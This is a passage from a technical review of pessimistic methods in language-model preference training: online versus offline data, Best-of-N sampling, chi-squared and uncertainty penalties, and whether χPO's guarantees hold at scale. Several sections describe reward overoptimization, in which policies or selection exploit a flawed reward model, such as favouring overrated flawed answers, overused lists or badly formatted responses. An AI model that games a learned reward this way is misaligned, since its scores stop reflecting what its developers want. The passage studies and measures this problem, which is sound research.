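To test whether coverage explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The shuffled dataset contains the same responses and labels, so any coverage coefficient computed from it is the same. Training on the shuffled pairs still gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on them in their original order would reproduce the online run.

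This is evidence against using a coverage coefficient alone to predict results. It does not contradict Song and colleagues' explanation that offline training lacks a check on the model's current responses. Training on shuffled data lacks that check too, because the data contain what an earlier policy generated at each stage. Running HyPO on the shuffled pairs would have tested this explanation directly.

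Coverage mattered more in other conditions. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winning response of each pair, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data also narrowed on two of the three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly.

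### Collecting new labels instead

The simple alternative is to have people or a trusted model compare the current model's own responses. The current model's coverage coefficient is then 1, because the new data come from that model. New labels can also correct errors that HyPO, DR-PO and BSPO leave in place, such as the overuse of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task. BSPO would treat lists as supported text, and a policy could make them several times more likely with little increase in KL divergence. Labelers' comparisons of the new lists with ordinary answers could have corrected the reward model, which was overrating lists.

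How much new labels help depends on which responses are labeled. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with a strong policy from the end of an online run, had the gold model label them, and trained the original starting model on them offline. The trained model was only slightly better than the starting model, even though the responses in the pairs were much better than the starting model's own. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Even these pairs did not consistently beat the original dataset, whose responses already resembled the starting model's. A developer therefore needs labels on what the model currently generates, and more of them as the model changes.

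None of these studies compares its method with an equal budget of new labels, so they cannot show when the extra expense is worthwhile. Tang and colleagues' online runs show that a model can improve by training on its own samples without new gold labels. But the proxy became less accurate on fresh responses as the policy moved away from the original data, and the win rate eventually fell too. HyPO and BSPO address this problem by limiting how far the policy can move, whereas new labels would make the proxy accurate on a wider range of responses.

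## Does pessimism help when choosing among sampled responses?

Pessimism helps when the reward model is weak and nobody knows how many responses are safe to sample. In tests from 2025 and 2026 on language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, it prevented most of the accuracy loss that otherwise occurs with Best-of-N at large N. With a better reward model or a well-chosen N, plain Best-of-N usually did about as well.

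### Why Best-of-N is a clean test

When preference training goes wrong, the cause may be the reward model, the data, the penalty or the optimizer. Best-of-N rules out most of these because the language model never changes and N alone sets how strongly the selection optimizes the learned reward. On math problems, a program can check the answer, so the true reward is known and coverage is easy to estimate. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, a policy that keeps only its correct answers has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.2, or 5.

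A small example shows why a larger N can do harm. Suppose a model gives three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 0 | 1.0 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of responses, and its root mean square error ε is only 0.032. But a flawed response wins whenever one appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N:

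| N | Chance that a flawed response wins | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 37 | 3.6% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at N = 37 and then falls to zero. A developer without access to the true reward could not tell where it peaks.

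### When Best-of-N is already optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the first analysis of how far Best-of-N can fall short when the reward model is imperfect. The paper has the same first author as the χPO paper. Write C for the comparator's coverage coefficient on the prompt, R for the largest possible reward, and ε for the reward error on the starting model's responses. Up to constants, and for N large enough relative to C,

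shortfall ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of drawing an overrated one, and it grows with N. Even at the best N, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves ε√C. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger than ε. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the error of Best-of-N does shrink this slowly, so a better proof could not remove the gap.

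The gap closes when the largest probability ratio between the comparator and the starting model is about as small as the average ratio. Calling the largest ratio C_max, they prove

shortfall ≤ R · e^(−N/C_max) + ε√N

Setting N to about C_max · log(R/ε) then makes Best-of-N optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In the example above, a policy that always gives an excellent response has a ratio of 10, so the formula gives an N of about 35, close to the best value of 37.

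The average and largest ratios can also differ greatly. Suppose a comparator policy puts 99% of its probability on a response it makes twice as likely and 1% on one it makes 1,000 times as likely. Its average ratio is about 12, but its largest is 1,000. Best-of-N would need so many samples to match every part of this policy that it would probably also draw overrated responses.

### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

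N has two jobs in Best-of-N, since it sets both the computing budget and the degree of caution. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm called inference-time pessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty from χPO without any training. The reward model is explicit here, so the algorithm can use the exact solution for a pure chi-squared penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · w(y), where w(y) = max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ) / β

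The cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a response with a learned reward below λ has no chance of selection. The algorithm samples from this distribution as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the starting model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of w over these responses is 1. This takes one sort and one pass through the scores.
3. Draw responses again, one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest weight any response could have.
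4. Return the first response accepted. If none of N draws succeeds, return one more draw from the starting model.

The theory's recommended setting, β = ε/√C, is 0.01 in the example. With this β and unlimited samples, λ is 0.80 and the largest weight is 19.8. The algorithm always rejects ordinary responses, accepts excellent ones about half the time, and always accepts flawed ones. It needs about 20 draws on average and returns an excellent response 98% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.88.

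The algorithm is protected in this example because it usually accepts another response before reaching the flawed one. It does not detect the flaw, and would accept the flawed response immediately if it appeared. Raising N to a million would make the estimate of λ more accurate but would not make the algorithm consider more responses before accepting one.

Once N exceeds roughly R/β times a logarithm, the shortfall has the same three-term bound as χPO's, which does not depend on N. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. It guarantees a minimum quality, but they note that accuracy can still drop as N grows if it starts above that minimum. The minimum is low in the example, where the bound, ignoring constants, allows a shortfall of 0.3 and the actual shortfall is 0.02.

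The choice of β still matters. At β = 0.1, the example's average true reward is 0.68, because the algorithm often returns ordinary responses. The average is 0.80 at β = 0.001, and at β = 0.0001 the algorithm returns only flawed responses. Even at β = 0.01, it scores only slightly higher than Best-of-N with the ideal N (0.88 versus 0.86), and the larger benefit is that extra computation can't ruin the result.

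A KL penalty would be much harder to apply this way, because rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the largest factor by which the policy raises any response's probability. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, as before, a KL penalty needs about 22,000 draws and the chi-squared penalty needs about 10.

### Tests with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested five language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset, and the college math and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and resampled from these 50 times.

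The table gives results on GSM8K for the smallest and largest reward models. Each figure, shown with its standard error, is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from the same language model. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the chi-squared method had the same budget.

| Language model | Small reward model, Best-of-N | Small reward model, chi-squared | Large reward model, Best-of-N | Large reward model, chi-squared |
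|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, 7B | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.9 | 5.9 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 |
| Llama 3, 3B | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 5.2 ± 1.3 | 30.5 ± 1.4 | 29.7 ± 1.2 |

With the small reward model, Best-of-N did worse than a single response for every language model. The chi-squared method avoided this, but its gains over a single response were small, and for the two Phi models they were within the noise. With the large reward model, Best-of-N beat the chi-squared method in every comparison, by a clear margin for Mistral.

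The same pattern holds across all the tasks. The chi-squared method had the higher average in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the individual differences are too small to be meaningful.

The comparison also favors the chi-squared method, because it used the best β for each case while N stayed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues say that Best-of-N performs about as well when N is properly tuned. Their method's clear loss with Mistral is odd, since a small enough β makes it almost identical to Best-of-N. They may not have tried values of β that small.

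Some of these results test the theory, while others only show an improvement. The bound predicts the rise and fall of Best-of-N with the small reward model, although Gao and colleagues had already observed it. The near-tie between the pessimistic method and Best-of-N with a well-tuned N is more informative, because the theory predicts that too. When answers are either right or wrong, a policy that keeps only the correct ones raises all of their probabilities by the same factor. The largest ratio of new to original probability then equals the average ratio, and Best-of-N should be close to optimal. The experiments largely did not test the theory's other prediction, that Best-of-N falls behind when these ratios differ. Results on 128 open-ended AlpacaEval questions were too noisy to separate the methods.

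Accuracy under the chi-squared method stayed level or rose as N grew, also as predicted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that stops at the first accepted response will level off even if the chi-squared penalty is the wrong one. The researchers attribute small dips at low β to a practical shortcut they used, which was to return the Best-of-N response instead of a random one when the algorithm accepted nothing. They add that avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning β.

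The large reward model shows a limit of the worst-case view. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, it gave its highest score to a right answer. In such a case, a large N is harmless and caution can only lower accuracy. The theory summarizes the reward model by its average squared error, which does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

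Two responses with the same learned reward get the same weight in the chi-squared method, however strange one of them is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the reward of each response by its own estimated uncertainty:

cautious reward = r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not a cutoff. T is the list of numbers that an early part of the reward model computes for a prompt and response, and P is a smaller network that learns to predict those numbers. The researchers trained P on the language model's own responses to GSM8K training questions, without correctness labels. P should predict well for responses like those and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Online reinforcement learning uses the same kind of error as an exploration bonus, called curiosity. The researchers instead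 use it as a penalty, which they call caution.

They tested it on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using the same 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that did worst in the tests above. N ran from 1 to 512. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N and at N = 512:

| Task | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best N | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
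| MATH-500, best N | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, best N | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution beat plain Best-of-N by 3.3 percentage points, even when Best-of-N used its best N. The chi-squared method usually didn't beat Best-of-N at its best N. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, but in the table it falls 1.5 points from its peak. On MATH-500, the advantage at the best N is 2.1 points or less, and with 500 questions a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

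The other two tasks test transfer, because P was trained only on GSM8K questions. On these tasks, the penalty alone did better than the reward and penalty together. The theory of pessimism doesn't predict this improvement, because pessimism is supposed to correct an informative reward, and here the best policy was to ignore the reward and choose the most familiar response. The experiments don't include majority voting, which would be a natural comparison because it returns the most common answer and needs no reward model.

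Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts required the final answer in a fixed form, and Yu and colleagues observe that responses that ignored this often got high rewards and high uncertainty. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. BIG-Bench Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score far above 1.7%, so most of the responses selected there at N = 512 probably had no answer that the grading program could read. A rule that discarded badly formatted responses would have been an easy and useful control.

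In a further experiment on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when P predicted the output of a random network, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's internal numbers. Unfamiliarity therefore has to be measured using those internal numbers. In a second experiment, larger versions of P predicted them more accurately but gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted well for unusual responses.

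The method works well with a range of penalty weights, but not with every weight. On a scale from 0 (only the reward counts) to 1 (only the penalty counts), weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% at N = 512. A weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%, hardly better than no penalty. The paper lists 0.2 as the setting for its experiments, but its main GSM8K results match those for 0.8.

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified case in which responses are random vectors from a normal distribution. The true reward is a linear function of some of their features, and the learned reward is correct on those features but also depends on irrelevant ones. As N grows, the true reward obtained with caution approaches the best attainable, while Best-of-N still falls short by a fixed fraction. If the relevant and irrelevant features vary independently and contribute equally to the learned reward, Best-of-N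 obtains 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best attainable reward.

Yet in that independent case, the true reward under Best-of-N keeps rising with N, though more slowly than it could. The theorem explains why pessimism might do better, but not why accuracy falls in the experiments. It also does not establish that a real network's prediction error is at least as large as the reward error, which the general argument for pessimism requires.

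### A lower bound from confidence intervals

A third approach uses classical statistics to estimate uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025; not the team behind RPO) account for some labelers being more reliable than others. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability score that depends on what is known about the labeler. If one response's reward is higher by 1, a labeler with a score of 2 prefers that response 88% of the time, one with a score of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time, and one with a score of −1 prefers it 27% of the time.

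The reward is linear in known features φ(x, y), as in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic maximum likelihood, and the reliability score is linear in features of the labeler. The algorithm estimates the two sets of weights in alternation, because fitting both at once is not a convex problem. As the number of comparisons n grows, the errors in the weights approach a normal distribution, which gives a confidence interval for every reward. The pessimistic rule returns the sampled response with the highest lower end:

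lower end = r̂(x, y) − q · √( φᵀ S φ / n )

S is the estimated covariance matrix of the reward weights, scaled by n, and q sets the confidence level (1.96 for the usual 95%). Because S is computed from the feature differences between compared responses, it avoids the weakness of Zhang and colleagues' measure, which counts responses one by one. S also accounts for uncertainty about the labelers' reliability, which widens the intervals.

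Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the rule's shortfall against the truly best of the N candidates. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many labels halve it. This single-policy guarantee, with the best candidates as the comparator, requires varied data, an algorithm that starts close to the true weights, and only weak interaction between the reward and reliability estimates.

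The theorem also requires q to be large enough for one region to contain all the true reward weights at once. With a fixed number of features, that q is roughly the square root of the number of features. A reward model whose last layer outputs 4,096 numbers would need a q of about 64, over 30 times the 1.96 used for an ordinary 95% interval. That interval is a sensible practical choice, but the theorem does not cover it for a model of this size.

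In simulations with three reward features and two reliability features, 95% intervals for the weights contained the true value 94.8 to 95.8% of the time. This confirms the statistical theory in a case where all its assumptions hold. But the intervals were wide. Their average length was 2.5 with 200 comparisons and 1.3 with 600, while no true weight was larger than 0.5. Liu and colleagues also report that the pessimistic rule can improve on plain Best-of-N with real language models. This is evidence of a benefit, but testing the 1/√n rate would require repeating the experiment with different numbers of labels.

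### What selection costs

All of these methods use extra compute for each answer instead of once during training. At 300 tokens per response, sampling 512 responses takes about 150,000 tokens per question, and sampling 8,192 takes about 2.5 million. Pessimism adds little compute to the sampling. Caution needs two more network passes per response, which take about as much compute as the reward and can run in parallel with it. The confidence-interval rule needs one small matrix calculation per response.

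The chi-squared method can stop drawing early in its second stage, and a larger β makes it stop sooner. But its first stage still needs N scored responses to set the cutoff. Huang and colleagues reused those responses in the second stage, which avoids generating and scoring a new set. In theory, reaching the optimal shortfall takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error, and no method that only samples and scores responses can do it with fewer. Best-of-N needs only about 1/ε^(2/3) samples to reach its best shortfall, but that shortfall is worse. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 requires 1,000 samples for the optimal shortfall and 100 for best-of-N's.

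## Did the guarantees hold at language model scale?

Developers cannot yet rely on the guarantees. Each assumption behind them is doubtful or false for language models, and with realistic numbers the bound for χPO allows a shortfall thousands of times larger than the whole range of the reward. Some of the theory's qualitative predictions held: pessimistic methods declined more slowly in long training and tolerated weaker penalties. But almost any stronger penalty could produce that pattern. None of the language model experiments measured how fast the error shrinks with more data and better coverage, which is the prediction most specific to the theory.

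### What the χPO theorem assumes

χPO makes a good test case because its theorem covers general policy classes and several teams have run it on language models. The theorem first assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the best policy for the mixed objective. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each whole response by a weight that depends on its reward. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to convert these weights into token probabilities:

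new probability of a token = old probability × (average weight of responses that continue with this token) / (average weight of all responses from this point)

The averages cover everything the reference policy might write next, so if the network is writing a proof that succeeds or fails in its last line, it has to estimate the chance of success while writing the first. A large network may come close, but exact equality for every prompt is implausible, and the theorem does not cover approximate equality. Barla and colleagues also point out how expressive the policy class must be. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyze a variant of DPO with an explicit allowance for this gap. They expect the gap to be small in heavily overparameterized networks but offer no measurement. A larger network also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the bound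 grows with the number of policies the network can represent.

The theorem also assumes that no policy in the class has an implicit reward difference above some limit V, for any two responses to any prompt. This is hard to satisfy because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a whole response. If training makes each of 200 tokens in a preferred response 5% more likely, the response becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times more likely. At β = 0.05, its implicit reward is 0.49 under DPO and 865 under χPO. When the largest reward is 1, the χPO loss clips differences beyond 2. If the rejected response keeps its original probability, the pair reaches that threshold and stops influencing training once the preferred response is about 37 times more likely, which takes an increase of only 1.8% per token. A 5% increase per token makes a 53-token summary about 13 times more likely and a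 2,000-token answer about 10⁴² times more likely.

Clipping is harmful when the implicit difference falls too low. If training on other pairs makes a rejected response much more likely, the difference can drop below −2, where the loss stays at 2.1 and the gradient is zero. The pair that most needs correcting then has no influence on training. At the upper end, clipping acts like early stopping for each pair separately, which may explain part of χPO's tolerance of long training. Adding the same clipping to DPO would help to separate this effect from that of the chi-squared penalty.

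Clipping the loss also doesn't limit the policy itself, because updates from other pairs can still move it. Huang and colleagues note that one could in principle remove every policy that exceeds the limit, though this may be difficult in practice. Without the filter, a network could always give an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and V would have to exceed 10⁵⁸. But the filter would also remove policies that work well. At V = 2 and β = 0.05, no response may become more than about 37 times likelier, which keeps the KL distance below about 3.6. In Chang and colleagues' test, the PPO policy that won 62% of comparisons with human-written summaries had a KL distance of 16.

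The theorem also describes the policy that exactly minimizes the loss, whereas gradient descent stops somewhere near it at best. Yang and colleagues make this error explicit. For each pair, they take the log of the preferred response's probability divided by the rejected one's, and compare the trained policy with the best policy in the class. Leaving out constants, the typical difference is at most

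√( loss gap / κ )

The loss gap is the excess over the best policy's loss, and κ is p(1 − p) for the pair with the most extreme predicted preference p. With a gap of 0.01, the error term is 0.2 if every predicted preference is 50%, and 3.2 if one pair reaches 99.9%. An error of 3.2 changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of about 24. Yang and colleagues say developers can verify the condition from training diagnostics, but developers see only the loss, and the gap also depends on the lowest loss the policy class can reach. The χPO theorem does not include this error term.

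Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the best KL-penalized policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That condition can fail. Suppose the preferred response starts out 1,000 times less likely than the rejected one, its reward is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies their relative probability by e⁵, or about 148, so the worse response remains about seven times likelier. But the claim about DPO seems too strong. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss has its minimum at this same policy, because the loss depends only on the change from the reference policy. The two methods give different results when data are limited and a single label per pair lets DPO raise the preferred response's relative probability without limit. The example does show that a penalty can preserve the reference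 policy's mistakes, an effect that appears as bias in the χPO bound.

Huang and colleagues prove that one value of β works well against every comparator at once, but that value depends on the true reward and the coverage of all the policies. They say it is unclear how to find it from data. In practice, developers tune β with a judge or a gold reward, which adds information that the preference data do not contain. Held-out preference labels are a poor substitute. When Barla and colleagues chose the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, they got a worse model than the best one available.

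### Preferences that no reward function explains

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a reward function exists and that the logistic function turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Many preference datasets cannot be used to test the first part. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain a preference cycle, and neither can UltraFeedback's labels, because they come from numerical scores. Some experiments clearly violate the second part. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred, but under the Bradley-Terry model a response is certain to be preferred only if the reward difference is infinite.

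If no reward function exists, Huang and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out a single-policy guarantee. A small example with three responses shows why. The data contain only A and B, in equal shares:

| Comparison | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins against B | 50% | 50% |
| A wins against C | 75% | 0% |
| B wins against C | 0% | 75% |

No policy beats A on average in situation 1, and none beats B in situation 2. Both A and B have a coverage coefficient of 2, so a single-policy guarantee would mean learning a nearly unbeaten policy in either situation. But every label is a coin flip between A and B in both situations, so collecting more labels doesn't help tell them apart. Even with the safest choice, which is to give each response a third of the time, some other policy wins 58% of the comparisons against it in each situation.

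This difficulty would not arise if the preferences came from a reward function. Because A and B tie, their rewards would be equal, so they would do equally well against C and the learner could choose either. But no reward function fits the table, because in situation 1 A beats C and C beats B, yet A and B tie.

The theorem holds even when the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct. Under one of them, the expected gap is at least 1/8, which on Huang and colleagues' scale means that some opponent wins about 53% of the time. Their iterative version of χPO avoids the problem only if the data cover a good reply to every policy. In the example, C is the best reply to B in situation 1, and the data never contain it. The theorem does not establish how far human preferences depart from a reward function, so it does not show that χPO fails on ordinary preference data.

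### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose that all the assumptions hold and the developer somehow chooses the best β. Up to a constant, the χPO bound is then

shortfall ≤ V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(number of policies) / n )

Take a largest reward R of 1, an implicit reward limit V of 2, a comparator with a coverage coefficient C of 10, and 100,000 comparisons. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(16 billion) policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. The bound becomes

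2 × 7.39 × √( 10 × 1.1 × 10¹⁰ / 100,000 ) ≈ 15,600

The reward can't exceed 1, so the bound says nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 2.4 quadrillion comparisons.

The bound is also useless for choosing β. The best value here is about 1,560, at which no response can become even 0.1% more likely, so following the bound would leave the model almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues' experiments used values of 0.05 and 0.005. At 0.05, the overoptimization term in their theorem is about 480 million. The theory may still explain why the experiments went well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

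Two of these inputs are generous. R = 1 means that the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. If it wins 95% of the time, R is about 3 and the bound rises to about 2.5 million. A coverage coefficient of 10 is reasonable for a modest goal, since a policy that always returns the truly best of about 20 samples has roughly that coefficient. Stronger optimization produces much larger coefficients. The average of a ratio is never smaller than the exponential of its average logarithm, so the coefficient C is at least e^KL. Chang and colleagues' PPO policy has a KL distance of 16.3, which puts its coefficient at 12 million or more.

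One could object that counting parameters greatly overstates a network's effective complexity. Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same probabilities, and training starts from the reference policy and explores only a small part of the space. Networks also predict held-out labels far better than a parameter count would suggest. The proof can use a tighter measure called the covering number, which is the number of policies needed for every policy in the class to be close to at least one of them.

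This helps, but the bound is still too large. Suppose the implicit reward is linear and has only 4,096 adjustable weights, as if training changed only the final layer of a reward model. At an accuracy of 0.01, the logarithm of the covering number is about 19,000, and the bound is still 20. Even a model with a single 16-bit parameter, which allows 65,536 policies, has a bound of 0.49, about half the range of the reward. The factor V · e^(2R) and the worst-case reasoning therefore need improvement as well. PEPO's bound suggests that some improvement is possible, since it contains only e^(R/2), though it applies to finite lists of prompts and responses. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that some exponential dependence on R is unavoidable with fixed data.

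A tighter measure of complexity would have to reflect how much training can change the implicit rewards of whole responses, starting from the reference policy, and be computable for a real network. It would also have to account for the trained policy's dependence on the labels, so observing after training that the weights moved little is not enough.

Another option is to measure the reward error ε directly and put it into the three-term form of the bound. With C at 10, an ε of 0.1 gives a total of about 0.95 even at the best β, which is barely informative. The bound becomes useful only when ε is closer to the 0.01 of the earlier example. This version doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but measuring ε requires true reward differences, which are available only in experiments with a gold reward. Accuracy on held-out labels isn't a substitute for ε, because a model can rank every pair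 correctly and still get the size of the differences wrong.

### A faster rate for KL-regularized objectives

The bounds so far shrink in proportion to 1/√n. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of 1/n with a KL penalty and a single-policy coverage condition. A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one action per situation, like a prompt with one response. The 1/n result appears at first to contradict the claim that a KL penalty is too weak.

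The faster rate comes from the shape of the objective. Reward minus a KL penalty has a single smooth peak, so a small error in the policy costs little, just as a small step away from a hilltop loses little height. Zhao and colleagues' proof leads to the bound

shortfall ≤ (1/β) · average squared reward error on the best policy's responses

The average squared error and the shortfall both shrink as 1/n. With four times as much data, the shortfall shrinks to a quarter, rather than to half as it would at a 1/√n rate.

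But this shortfall is in reward minus the KL penalty, and the comparison is with the best policy by that measure. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward. To convert one into the other, one has to add back the penalty that the comparator paid. If the squared error is A/n, this gives

shortfall in true reward ≤ A / (βn) + β · KL(comparator ‖ π₀)

Reducing β shrinks the second term but increases the first. The best β gives 2√(A · KL / n), which is again the slower rate. A can also grow as β falls, because a weaker penalty lets the best policy move further from the data.

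The algorithm behind the result uses ordinary pessimism as well as the KL penalty. It first subtracts an uncertainty term from each estimated reward, and the proof needs this step. When every estimate is too low, the policy moves away from the responses with the largest errors, so those errors carry less weight. Without the subtraction, the policy can move toward responses whose rewards are overestimated, which gives those errors more weight. An earlier analysis of the same objective without pessimism needed all-policy coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later method without pessimism avoids this condition, but its bound has an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

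Ji and colleagues also work out when the fast rate applies. For S prompts and A responses, let C be the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Leaving out logarithms and constants,

shortfall ≤ S·A·C / (βn) if β is above √(S·A·C / n)

shortfall ≤ √(S·A·C / n) if β is below that value

They prove lower bounds that match both lines, so no algorithm can do much better in this setting. If S·A·C/n is 0.0001, the rate changes at β = 0.01. The shortfall is then 0.001 at β = 0.1, but 0.01 at any β below 0.01. In a typical preference dataset, S/n is close to 1, so the threshold lies above 1. PEPO's bound was uninformative for the same reason. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty that strong lets training change the model only a little, so the fast rate has no practical use there.

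*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a 1/n rate for the opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), again with a pessimistic algorithm.

With a chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues get the 1/n rate without pessimism or any coverage condition. The penalty keeps both the best policy and the trained one close enough to the reference policy that only errors on the reference policy's responses matter. If ε is the typical size of those errors, the shortfall in the penalized objective is at most about ε²/β. Adding back the comparator's penalty gives ε²/β + βC, where C is again the coverage coefficient, which matches the χPO bound apart from constants.

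KL is therefore weaker for the same reason in both sets of results. Under a chi-squared penalty, the bound contains the squared error on responses like those in the data. Under a KL penalty, it contains the squared error on the best policy's responses, which can be up to e^(1/β) times as large. Even this weaker bound requires a pessimistic reward estimate.

### Which predictions came true?

A bound can be far too loose and still describe correctly how performance changes. The theory makes several predictions of this kind:

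| Prediction for pessimistic methods | Closest language model test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less decline in long training | χPO on TL;DR; PEPO on UltraFeedback | Confirmed relative to DPO, though χPO also declined at one setting |
| Tolerance of a weak penalty | χPO on TL;DR | Confirmed relative to DPO at one weak setting |
| No large fall below the reference policy | Chi-squared penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test | None of five runs fell below it |
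| Error halves with four times the data | None with a fixed comparator | Open |
| Error doubles when the comparator's coverage coefficient is four times larger | None with a fixed dataset size | Open |

The first two predictions have the most support, but they do little to distinguish this theory from the simpler explanations already given, which are that χPO applies a larger total penalty and that PEPO combines several models. χPO also scored higher with the weaker penalty after four epochs, which counts against the theory.

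The third prediction matters most to a developer who wants to avoid damaging a model, but there is little evidence for it. Huang and colleagues report χPO's win rates against a baseline but not the starting model's, so their table can't show whether χPO ever did worse than the starting model. In Rashidinejad and Tian's tests, χPO improved on the starting model in all four setups, but so did DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is more informative because one of its five KL runs collapsed, though it didn't use the usual KL penalty. A proper test would compare the pessimistic model with its starting model under conditions that reliably ruin ordinary training.

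The direct tests of the predicted rates used much smaller problems. Zhao and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions, averaging 100 trials at each dataset size n. The shortfall in the penalized objective fell roughly as 1/n under both KL and chi-squared penalties. They then varied coverage in a linear problem by collecting data with three policies. Worse coverage consistently increased the shortfall under the KL penalty, while under the chi-squared penalty the shortfall was nearly the same for all three policies once there were enough data.

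The pattern was similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. One data policy chose among the ten digits at random, and the other chose 0 more than half the time. The difference between them lasted until the dataset was fairly large under a KL penalty, but disappeared sooner under a chi-squared penalty. These results support the analysis of the penalized objective but don't test the claim about true reward, and each problem has only a few possible actions.

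Existing language model results offer only indirect hints about the rate. Rashidinejad and Tian trained χPO on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and about 61,000 from UltraFeedback. All else equal, the theory would predict a shortfall about one third as large on the bigger dataset. χPO's AlpacaEval score was about 2 points higher with the bigger dataset, whether it was trained on existing responses or the model's own. But the prompts and labels also differed, and neither shortfall can be calculated because the best attainable score is unknown.

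The results of Aouad and colleagues are a better match than they first appear. They found that peak gold reward grows roughly like the square root of log n, which looks nothing like a 1/√n rate. But a single-policy guarantee applies to every comparator at once, and more data make it possible to compete with more ambitious ones. Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution and that a comparator with coefficient C gains about √(2 log C) standard deviations. Leaving out constants, the guaranteed gain is then the largest value of

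√(2 log C) − √(C / n)

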